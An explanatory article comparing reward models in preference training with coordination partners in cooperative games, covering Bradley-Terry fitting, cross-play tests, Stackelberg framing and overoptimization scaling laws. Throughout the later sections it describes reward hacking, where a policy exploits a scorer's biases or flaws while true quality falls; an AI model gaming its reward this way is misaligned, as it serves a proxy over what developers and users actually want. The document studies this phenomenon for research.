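# Passive scorers and acting teammates: how reward models differ from coordination partners in training

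## What are the two kinds of training being compared?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy gives a probability to each action it could take in a given situation. After each try it receives a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. In one kind of training, common for chatbots, a second model computes the reward from the policy's finished answer. In the other, common in research on games and robots, the policy works on a task with another agent, and the reward depends on what both of them do.

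Either kind of training can produce a policy that does well only with the particular reward model or partner it trained with. Researchers who study cooperative games have a standard test for this problem and several remedies. Whether these carry over to language models depends on how the two training set-ups are built.

### Training from preferences

The chatbot method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a language model that already writes passable answers. The model produces two answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that researchers collect comparisons instead of grades because people find it easier to compare two answers than to put an absolute number on one. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe became standard around the time ChatGPT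 came out, used 33,000 prompts at this stage, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The next step turns the comparisons into scores. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x, y)$. To fit it, developers assume that scores and choices hang together by the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s:

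$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt doesn't change it.

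Fitting means choosing the network's parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. In practice the developers minimise a sum with one term for each comparison, where $y^+$ is the answer the person chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected:

$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))\big)\Big)$$

The term is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores it two points below, so most of the change to the parameters comes from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

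The formula assumes that people judge answers on one common scale of quality, with some noise. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on voting theory, examines what happens when people really disagree. The fit still produces one score per answer. With unlimited data and complete freedom in setting the scores, it ranks answers by how often a randomly chosen person prefers them to a randomly drawn rival answer. The scores therefore depend on who compared the answers and which rivals were in the pool, so two reward models fitted to different data can disagree even if both were fitted correctly.

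Many developers now use a general-purpose language model as the scorer instead of fitting one to comparisons. The model grades each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) write such a judge's score as the sum of the answer's true quality, the judge's biases (such as favoring long answers or answers that praise themselves) and random noise. They call the score used in training the proxy reward and the true quality the gold reward. The same distinction applies to a fitted reward model, and in both cases training can optimize only the proxy.

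With a scorer in hand, training turns to the policy $\pi$. The standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the language model as it stood before this stage. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the answers the policy now gives, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become than it was under the reference. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the policy drifts. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. (Papers differ on the notation. Halpern and colleagues write the weight as $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$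 in their survey means a weak penalty.)

If training could reach the exact optimum, the result would have a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equal probability and the reward model scores one of them 0.2 points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy gives the higher-scoring answer 55% of the two answers' combined probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, a weaker penalty, that share rises to 88%. If the 0.2-point lead was a mistake, the weaker penalty has let a small scoring error produce a strong preference in the trained policy.

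### Why this is a one-step choice

In most reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation the learner faces next, as a chess move leads to a new position. In standard preference training, the policy answers a prompt drawn from a dataset, the scorer returns a number, and the episode ends. The answer does not affect which prompt comes next.

Such a problem is called a contextual bandit. "Bandit" refers to the one-armed bandit, a slot machine where the player pulls one lever and gets one payout. "Contextual" means that the player sees some information before choosing. Here the context is the prompt and the action is the whole answer, so Wu and colleagues describe single-turn RLHF as a contextual bandit with a KL penalty. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same kind of problem as a sequential decision process that lasts one step.

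Although a language model produces an answer one word at a time, the whole answer counts as one action because the reward model scores the complete answer and, as Lambert explains, implementations usually do not discount later words relative to earlier ones. Each word could instead be modeled as an action, but the one-step bandit accurately describes a single round of training against a fixed scorer. This description is more limited for conversations over several turns, which can be treated as longer problems, and for leading models in 2026, which go through many rounds of several kinds of training.

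### A cooperative game

In the standard test problem for teams of agents, two agents stand in a hallway with two doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other, with equal probability of either arrangement. At every step, each agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. The agents cannot talk to each other or see what the other does.

According to *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014), when both agents listen, each has a 15% chance of hearing the tiger behind the wrong door. Otherwise, the sounds carry no information. As soon as either agent opens a door, the tiger and the treasure are placed at random again and the game continues.

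The two agents share one reward. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) defines the reward for any number of agents, and the definition for two agents is as follows.

| What the two agents do | Shared reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −90 |
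| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

The +20 and the +9 match the rewards that *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) reports for the original two-player problem.

Opening the treasure door can thus bring 20, 9 or −90, depending on the other agent. Suppose both agents listen once, and then each opens the door away from the sound it heard. Each agent is right 85% of the time, so both are right 72% of the time, both are wrong 2%, and they open different doors the remaining 26%. The average reward for that step is about −9.6, which is worse than listening again. If both agents always heard the same sound, still with 85% accuracy, the same plan would earn an average of +9.5, because they would never open different doors.

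The general form of such a problem is a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, define it by listing its parts:

- a number of agents (two, in the hallway);
- a set of states (tiger on the left, tiger on the right), with a probability for each at the start;
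- a set of joint actions, one action from each agent taken together;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of the next state from the current state and the joint action;
- a set of joint observations, of which each agent receives only its own part, and a function giving their probabilities;
- a reward function $R(s, a)$ of the state $s$ and the joint action $a$, shared by the whole team;
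- a horizon, the number of steps $h$.

"Partially observable" refers to the closed doors and "decentralized" to the fact that each agent decides alone, from its own history of sounds and actions. A pair of policies, one per agent, is a joint policy. Its quality is the total reward it can expect:

$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

### Self-play and first meetings

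Self-play is the common way to find a good joint policy. The agents of a team learn together, usually as copies of one network, to maximise $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. The self-play score is the value of $J$ for a pair that trained together.

Agents trained together through self-play coordinate well with each other but can coordinate badly with partners they didn't train with. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with robots that meet head-on and must swerve. They pass safely if both swerve right or both swerve left. Each training run settles on one side at random, so robots from the same run never collide, but robots from separate runs crash half the time. Swerving right is a convention, meaning that it is as good as swerving left but works only if the partner does it too.

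In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) turned this failure into a research problem. Zero-shot coordination is the task of training agents separately so that they work together the first time they meet, with no time to adapt. The designers can agree beforehand on a learning algorithm, but not on the policies it produces. Each designer trains a whole team and keeps one agent, and the kept agents then play together.

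The score for such a meeting is the cross-play score. Let run $A$ produce the pair $(\pi_1^A, \pi_2^A)$ and run $B$ the pair $(\pi_1^B, \pi_2^B)$. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define it as the average over the two possible exchanges:

$$\mathrm{XP}(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(J(\pi_1^A,\pi_2^B) + J(\pi_1^B,\pi_2^A)\Big)$$

With more than two runs, researchers put the scores in a square table, with the first agent's run down the side and the second agent's run along the top. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. The gap is the average self-play score minus the average cross-play score. A large gap means that the agents rely on conventions private to their own run.

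The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can be very large. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can score at most 25 points. Hu and colleagues trained twelve teams with one of the leading methods of the time, varying the random seed and the network's design. The teams averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. But the gap varies, so it has to be measured in each case. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports the same comparison for simulated drivers from five separate runs, whose cross-play results closely matched self-play.

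In most such studies, the "separate" runs use the same code and differ only in their random seed, so they differ less than the work of two independent designers would. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this makes the test too easy by training agents with eleven variants of one algorithm's code. Cross-play scores were practically the same between agents from different variants (4.85) as between agents from the same variant (4.89). This suggests that sharing code doesn't make the test much easier, but the result covers only one algorithm in one game.

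### The analogy

The two literatures describe their problems in similar words. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes language models that exploit the "idiosyncrasies of the reward model" instead of doing what the developers wanted, so the score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. Wolski and colleagues say zero-shot coordination aims to keep agents from "over-optimizing for their training partners".

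In this analogy, a policy tuned to one reward model is like an agent tuned to one partner. Each has adjusted to the quirks of a single component, and a high score with that component doesn't show how much of the success depends on those quirks. Pairing the agent with a partner from another training run, or scoring the policy's answers with a reward model it never trained against, should reveal that dependence as a lower score.

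The similarity goes beyond wording. Lambert observes that a reward model plays a role like that of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, since it supplies the learning signal. A partner is likewise part of an agent's environment. Both failures also differ from plain overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does poorly on new ones. A policy trained too far against a reward model really does get better at earning that model's score, on new prompts as well as old, as Lambert stresses, and robots that always swerve right really do avoid each other. Researchers also already make the swap with language models. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses one reward model to steer a language model's answers and a different one to grade them, to check that the gains are not specific to the first.

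Still, the test was developed for partners that act. The second agent in the hallway opens doors, and the second robot swerves. A reward model only receives a finished answer and returns a number, so it is unclear whether the analogy holds.

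## Where does the other component enter the learner's problem?

The partner in the hallway affects the learner in three ways. If the partner opens a door, the tiger and the treasure move. If the partner does anything except listen, the learner's next sound carries no information. The reward also depends on the partner's action. When the learner opens the treasure door, the reward is 20 if the partner opens it too, 9 if the partner listens, and a heavy loss if the partner opens the tiger's door. If $a_1$ is the learner's action and $a_2$ is the partner's, then $a_2$ appears in the transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$, in the function that gives the probabilities of the sounds, and in the shared reward $R(s, a_1, a_2)$.

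In preference training, the reward model is the reward function $r(x, y)$ itself rather than an input to it, and it has no influence on which prompt comes next. Replacing a partner therefore changes one input to a fixed reward function, while replacing the reward model changes the function.

This resembles the distinction game theorists draw between passive surroundings and other agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* compares kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. Someone kicking the rock has to consider factors such as its mass and the slope, which don't depend on the kicker's plans. Someone kicking a person must expect them to dodge or hit back, depending on what they think the kicker will do. A reward model would be like the rock, and a partner would be like the person. But the entry makes an exception for people who are unconscious or tied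 up, and a partner that has stopped learning can be in a similar position.

### A partner that no longer learns

Suppose the partner's training has ended, and it now follows a fixed policy $\pi_2$ that gives a probability to each of its actions in each state. The learner can't see the partner's choice before making its own, so it can only go by averages:

$$\bar R(s,a_1)=\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,R(s,a_1,a_2), \qquad \bar T(s'\mid s,a_1)=\sum_{a_2}\pi_2(a_2\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_1,a_2)$$

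Averaging removes the partner's action from both functions, so the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which the reward and the rule for the next state depend only on the state and the learner's own action. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the best policy for this averaged problem is a best response to the frozen partner. The reduction is exact because expected reward is a weighted sum over the partner's actions, and it makes no difference whether the averaging happens before or after the learner's choice.

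If the partner has a memory, of sounds for example, that memory becomes part of the state. The learner can't observe the memory, so its problem is partially observable, but it is still a single-agent problem.

If the partner in the hallway always listens, the learner gets 9 for opening the treasure door, −101 for opening the tiger's door and −2 for listening. After one sound, it is 85% sure where the tiger is, and opening the other door would bring −7.5 on average. After two sounds from the same side, it is 97% sure, and opening the other door would bring +5.7 on average. The learner only has to decide how much evidence to collect, as it would if it were alone.

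The reduction goes furthest in a game that lasts one step. Hu and colleagues describe one in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. They get one point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. There is no state to track, so the averaged reward is a list of ten numbers, each the probability that the partner pulls that lever. If a frozen partner pulls lever 7 in 60% of games and lever 2 in the other 40%, the learner's average reward is 0.6 for lever 7, 0.4 for lever 2 and 0 for the rest.

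A reward model could replace this partner by scoring lever 7 at 0.6, lever 2 at 0.4 and every other lever at 0. Each policy would then have the same expected reward as before, so the best policy would not change. The two problems would still share a best policy if the designer added a KL penalty to both, because the formula for the optimum needs only the average reward of each action. The partner's rewards are noisier, because each is either 1 or 0, which may slow learning. But the learner's objective is the same whether the rewards come from a teammate or a scorer.

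In one respect the partner is more passive than a reward model. It chooses its lever without any information about the learner's choice, whereas a reward model computes its score from the learner's answer.

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, use a single template for reward models and acting partners. The learner solves a decision problem that depends on a quantity $x$ that someone else controls. If $x$ is the policy of another acting agent, it affects both the averaged reward and the averaged transitions, whereas the parameters of a reward model affect only the reward. This difference matters in a long game but not in a one-step game, which has no transitions to affect.

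### When both agents learn

In self-play the partner changes whenever the learner does. The averages $\bar R$ and $\bar T$ then change during training, and the learner is chasing a moving target. Garrido-Merchán notes that every run in which the agents learn simultaneously violates the condition for the reduction, and shows what can go wrong in a game with three actions:

| Shared reward | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
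|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays A | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Learner plays B | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Learner plays C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The highest reward is 10, when both play A. Early in training, though, the partner is still choosing among its three actions at random. Against such a partner, the learner averages −3.3 with A, −4.7 with B and 1.3 with C, so it shifts towards C. The partner faces the same rewards and shifts too, which raises C's average further. Once both have settled on C, they get 4 instead of 10, and neither has a reason to switch, because switching alone to A or B would give 0.

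If the partner had been frozen on A, the learner's averages would have been 10, −20 and 0 from the start, and the learner would have found the best action immediately. The averages depend as much on the partner's policy at that moment as on the game, so the reduction holds for a frozen partner but can't predict where two learners will end up.

A fixed reward model gives the same answer the same score throughout training, but developers can also retrain a reward model while the policy learns, which changes its scores. Both kinds of training can therefore use either a fixed or a changing component. Cross-play tests also normally pair agents that have finished learning. So passivity doesn't separate a reward model from a partner. Three other differences might separate them: what the reward measures, whether the component has a payoff, and what replaces it after training.

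### An outcome or an estimate

The lever partner and its matching reward model produce the same ten numbers. If the learner always pulls lever 7 with that partner, the team earns 0.6 points per round. But the reward model's 0.6 is only an estimate of how good the choice is, and the choice may be worthless.

If the game's reward is what the designers care about, further training that raises a learner's average reward with a frozen partner is an improvement, at least with that partner. When further training raises a policy's average score from a reward model, the gain may come from better answers or from the model's mistakes. Overoptimization against a scorer therefore has no exact equivalent in a game whose reward is the true goal.

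That last condition matters because people also write the reward functions of games and simulators, and they can leave things out. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to reach its destination as fast as possible and neglects safety. Adding a partner to the same simulator wouldn't make that reward a true outcome. Whether a reward is an outcome or an estimate thus depends on how well the reward function captures the goal. This distinction usually separates cooperative games from preference training, because researchers define success in a game by its score, whereas nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

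The designers may also want an agent that works with strangers, not just with its training partner. Its reward with the training partner then measures success exactly for that pair but only estimates it for the pairs they care about. In the lever game, agents that Hu and colleagues trained by self-play earned a full point with the partner from their own run but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Both kinds of training can therefore use a proxy for what the designers want, but a reward model's score can be wrong even for the answer it scores.

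### A payoff of its own

In an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. Teammates share one reward, so the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, because if one agent could gain by changing its policy, the whole team would gain, and the joint policy wouldn't have been the best. Garrido-Merchán proves that an equilibrium need not be the best joint policy, and the gap between the two can be arbitrarily large.

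Suppose both agents in the hallway always open the left door. They find the treasure half the time and the tiger half the time, for an average of −15 per step. They would do much better if both listened forever, at −2 per step, but neither agent can improve the result alone. If one switches to the right door, they open different doors and lose far more than 15 points. If one listens instead, the other still opens the left door alone, and the average falls to −46. Listening also doesn't help that agent choose better next time, because the sounds carry information only when both listen.

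A policy trained against a fixed reward model can't get stuck this way. Only the policy can change, so if no change would improve it, it is the best policy for that reward. Training may stop short of the best policy, but a better search could fix that. In the hallway, an agent could search perfectly and still stay at −15 as long as the other agent kept opening the left door.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, appear to disagree, since they call reward hacking a "structural equilibrium". In their model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among several aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's real aims. If the designer gives aspect $i$ the weight $w_i$ and the evaluation gives it $r_i$,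 the agent acts as if the weight were

$$\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i \ \text{ for a measured aspect}, \qquad (1-\lambda)\,w_i \ \text{ for an unmeasured one.}$$

Suppose two aspects matter equally to the designer, with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$. The evaluation measures only the first, with $r_1 = 1$, and $\lambda$ is one half. The agent's weights are then 1 and 0.5. If each aspect improves with the square root of the effort spent on it, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the measured aspect, although an even split would be best. True quality is about 5% lower than it would be with an even split.

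This is a clear account of how a partial measure distorts behaviour. But the evaluation stays fixed throughout the calculation and the designer makes no choices, so the agent solves a single maximisation problem. Its "equilibrium" is an optimum under a flawed reward. Calling it an equilibrium would be informative only if the model contained a second player who could respond.

A reward model does not usually act as that second player, because it is not rewarded for the scores it gives. If it chose its scores freely and shared the policy's reward, as a teammate would, its best move would be to give every answer the highest possible score. The policy would then earn the same reward for any answer. Neither could gain by changing, so this would be an equilibrium of a kind, but the scores would be useless. Developers instead fit the reward model before they train the policy, by minimising its error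 on human comparisons. When they refit it on the policy's own answers, that fitting error can act as a payoff, and *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses this situation as a game between the two.

Unlike a reward model, a coordination partner has a payoff, but the payoff matters only while the partner can still change in response to it. A frozen partner still shares in the reward but can no longer adapt. The payoff helps explain how two agents came to rely on a convention, but once one of them has stopped changing, it no longer affects what a new learner faces.

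### What takes its place after training

If the frozen partner in the lever game always pulls lever 7, the learner does the same and earns one point every time. Suppose the learner is then paired with an agent from another training run, which is equally likely to have settled on any of the ten levers. The learner's expected reward falls to 0.1. The drop comes from the partner's action, which is the other input to the reward, because the learner's action and the rules are unchanged.

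The learner would have learned the same policy from a reward model that gave lever 7 a score of 1 and the others 0. After training, however, another reward model would not normally replace the first. A user reads the chatbot's answer, and whether it is helpful doesn't depend on the score another model would have given it. Two identical training problems can therefore lead to different situations in use, even if the partner is frozen.

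The partner also affects what counts as a good policy. Hu and colleagues change the game so that one of the ten levers is worth only 0.9 points. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine full-value levers at random will get 0.11 points on average, because they match one time in nine. If both pick the 0.9 lever, they get 0.9. Self-play never leads to that lever, since a pair that trains together can agree on one worth a full point. The best lever therefore depends on whom the agent will meet, whereas the quality of a chatbot's answer doesn't depend in this way on the next scorer's habits.

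Some systems keep the scorer after training. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* deals with methods that use a reward model to steer a language model while it generates text, without changing the language model. Replacing the reward model in such a system changes the answers, but the user receives the answer, and the score is only a means of producing it. When a coordination partner is replaced, the new partner's own actions are part of the outcome.

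Of the three differences, this one holds most clearly when the other component is frozen. The difference between outcome and estimate also holds, provided that the game's reward is the actual goal.

### The designer as leader

So far the reward model has failed to qualify as a player. Somebody did choose it, though, and that choice can be part of a game. In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy. The other (the follower) observes the commitment and then chooses a best response. The leader can foresee the response and takes it into account:

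$$\pi_1^* \in \arg\max_{\pi_1}\; \max_{\pi_2 \in BR_2(\pi_1)} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

Here $u_1$ is the leader's payoff and $BR_2(\pi_1)$ is the set of the follower's best responses to $\pi_1$. The inner maximum means that if the follower has several best responses, it picks the one the leader prefers.

Moving first can be valuable. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, the leader chooses Top or Bottom and the follower chooses Left or Right. Each cell lists the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

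| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both choose at the same time, the leader plays Top, which is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower answers with Left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to tossing a coin between Top and Bottom, Left and Right are equally good for the follower. The follower picks Right, and the leader gets 3.5 on average.

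Garrido-Merchán reads preference training as a game of this type. The leader is the designer, who selects the reward model $r$ and the weight $\beta$ of the KL penalty. The follower is the policy optimiser, the training procedure that turns these choices into a policy. If $U$ stands for the quality of the policy as the designer would ideally judge it, the designer's problem is

$$\max_{r,\,\beta}\; U(\pi_{r,\beta}) \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_{r,\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

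On this reading, reward hacking is the follower's best response to a leader that has committed to a flawed reward. Garrido-Merchán compares it to a contractor who gets the most out of a badly written contract. The optimiser is working correctly, and a better one would come closer to that best response, including the hacking. The KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy near the reference. Reward design is the single-agent case of mechanism design, which is the study in economics of how to design incentives. The designer succeeds if the intended behaviour also earns the most reward.

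*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* shows that the designer's best choice in this game may be a reward model that misstates what users want. Suppose a language model answers a political question with a left-leaning reply 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the designer uses these values as the rewards and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the neutral reply only 23% of the time, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the original model. The user's average value is 1.23. If the designer instead sets the rewards to 0 and 3, the neutral reply rises to 69% and the average value to 1.69.

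The same work proves a general rule for rewards that must lie between 0 and some cap $B$. For each prompt, the best reward gives $B$ to every answer whose value to the user is above the average that the resulting policy delivers, and 0 to every answer below that average. In the political example, with a cap of 3, this threshold is 1.69, so the rewards of 0 and 3 are already the best available. A higher cap would let the policy move further from the reference, where a mistaken estimate of the user's values can do more harm.

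This complicates the idea that a reward model's number is an estimate. A designer who solves the leader's problem estimates what users value, then uses that estimate to choose the scores that will produce the best policy. The 0 and the 3 therefore don't have to describe the answers accurately.

Most developers don't solve the leader's problem in full. Chakraborty and colleagues object that when training goes through several rounds, the standard way of fitting a reward model ignores the fact that earlier reward models shaped the policy whose answers people compare. A leader who took this into account would consider how changing the reward would change the policy, and therefore the data. In Chakraborty and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, an algorithm that did so needed up to 63% fewer samples. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* points out that the algorithm relies on second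 derivatives, which are impractical to compute for large language models. The usual developer moves first without working out how the policy will respond, so it is less surprising when the policy's best response is unwelcome.

Researchers have also modelled other parts of preference training as leader and follower. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, gives both roles to policies. When a policy is trained on a fixed reward model, though, the designer and the optimiser are the natural players, because a player needs options and a payoff by which to rank them. The designer can choose among many reward models and cares how the policy turns out. The optimiser can choose among many policies and ranks them by score minus penalty. The reward model is the designer's move. When the rewards in the political example changed from 1 and 2 to 0 and 3, the designer made a different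 move and the optimiser responded.

If anyone in preference training plays the partner's role, it is the designer. The two agents in the hallway share one reward and can fail badly without any conflict between them, but the designer and the optimiser maximise different things. This is true even if the reward model is perfectly accurate, because the optimiser's objective still contains the KL penalty and the user's doesn't.

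## Is exploiting a reward model the same failure as a private convention?

A policy trained on a reward model could go wrong for the same reason as an agent trained with a single partner, even though a reward model is not a player. Both failures can be worked out by hand in small examples, and researchers have measured both at full scale.

### Ten levers

Hu and colleagues' modified lever game has nine levers worth 1 point and one worth 0.9. Suppose both players always pull lever 7, which is worth 1. If one of them switches to another lever, their choices no longer match and the team gets nothing. Neither player gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. The same holds for every other lever, including the one worth 0.9, because a player who switched alone to a better lever would also get nothing. The game has ten equilibria of this kind, and in nine of them the team gets the highest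 possible score.

Self-play reaches one of the nine full-value levers by breaking a tie. If both players start by choosing at random, each full-value lever earns 0.1 on average and the 0.9 lever earns 0.09. Then, by chance, one player pulls lever 7 slightly more often. That raises lever 7's average for the other player, who also starts pulling it more often, and this continues until both always pull it and earn 1 point per game. In another run, chance leads both players to lever 2 instead.

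Nothing in the game distinguishes the nine full-value levers, so a run is equally likely to settle on any of them, and players from separate runs average the same 0.11 points as strangers who pick one at random. But any particular pair gets either 1 point in every game or nothing in every game, because both policies are fixed. (Hu and colleagues propose a training method, Other-Play, that leads both players to the 0.9 lever.)

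Having another player in the game isn't enough to cause this problem. Treutlein and colleagues contrast cooperative games with two-player zero-sum games such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss and all optimal policies are interchangeable. In a zero-sum game, an optimal policy guarantees its player at least a certain average result against any opponent, and the opponent's optimal policy guarantees that the player gets no more than that. Optimal policies from separate training runs therefore get exactly that result on average when they play each other. In the lever game, an optimal policy has no such guarantee, because its reward depends on its partner choosing the same lever.

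### The same failure in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues showed in 2020 that the lever problem also arises in Hanabi, a complicated game. Their agents scored 23.97 points with their own partners and 2.52 with partners from other runs. They also identified some of the conventions. One agent hinted at cards of a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. A team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a wrong card.

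People had trouble with such partners too. Twenty members of a board game club each played a game with a leading self-play agent. The pairs averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of the games. The same agent had averaged 20.99 points in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so its cross-play score was a poor guide to how it would do with people.

A low cross-play score shows that agents relied on a convention, but not how much the convention helped them. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures this more directly. For each card played, Fukushima and Puphal calculate the chance that the play fails, using only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. They then subtract the actual failure rate. The difference is 1.6 percentage points for agents trained to take hints literally, 21.7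 for the agents in the study that read the most into hints, and 26.2 for people on an online Hanabi platform.

Part of the difference could come from partners who simply hint at playable cards. But when Fukushima and Puphal blocked several of the situations in which agents relied most on conventions, the agents' scores fell by 1.84 points, so the conventions were helping the team play cards correctly. A convention does harm only when the partner doesn't share it, and the people on the platform belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so their partners know them.

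### Gold reward rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known measurement of overoptimization. Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far a policy can be optimized for a proxy score before real quality suffers. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, holding out a tenth for testing.

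They then used each proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest score, so the policy itself never changes. In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on the proxy's scores, in most of these runs without a KL penalty. To compare different amounts of optimization, Gao and colleagues took the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy as a distance, $d$. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. The gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, followed these curves:

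$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the curves to the data, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much optimization helps at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the proxy's errors erode that gain.

With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=2$ (about 150 answers) with a gain of 1. The gain falls to 0.75 at $d=3$ (about 22,000 answers) and to zero at $d=4$, while the proxy score keeps rising. The reinforcement learning curve also has a single peak, at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and its gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that value of $d$.

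Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked later and higher. A policy five times as large gained less from training but peaked at almost the same distance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training earlier.

### What later work revised

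Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, and $M$ comparisons are available, they prove in a simplified model that the average gain in gold reward satisfies

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

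Here $\sigma$ is the spread of gold rewards among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ answers. Even someone who knew which of those answers was best could gain only the amount by which the best of $2M$ random draws exceeds the average, and for a bell curve that amount grows very slowly with $M$.

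The KL budget $K$ should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data justifies raising $K$ by only about 2.3. Beyond that, the data can't support any further gain, and the policy risks overoptimization.

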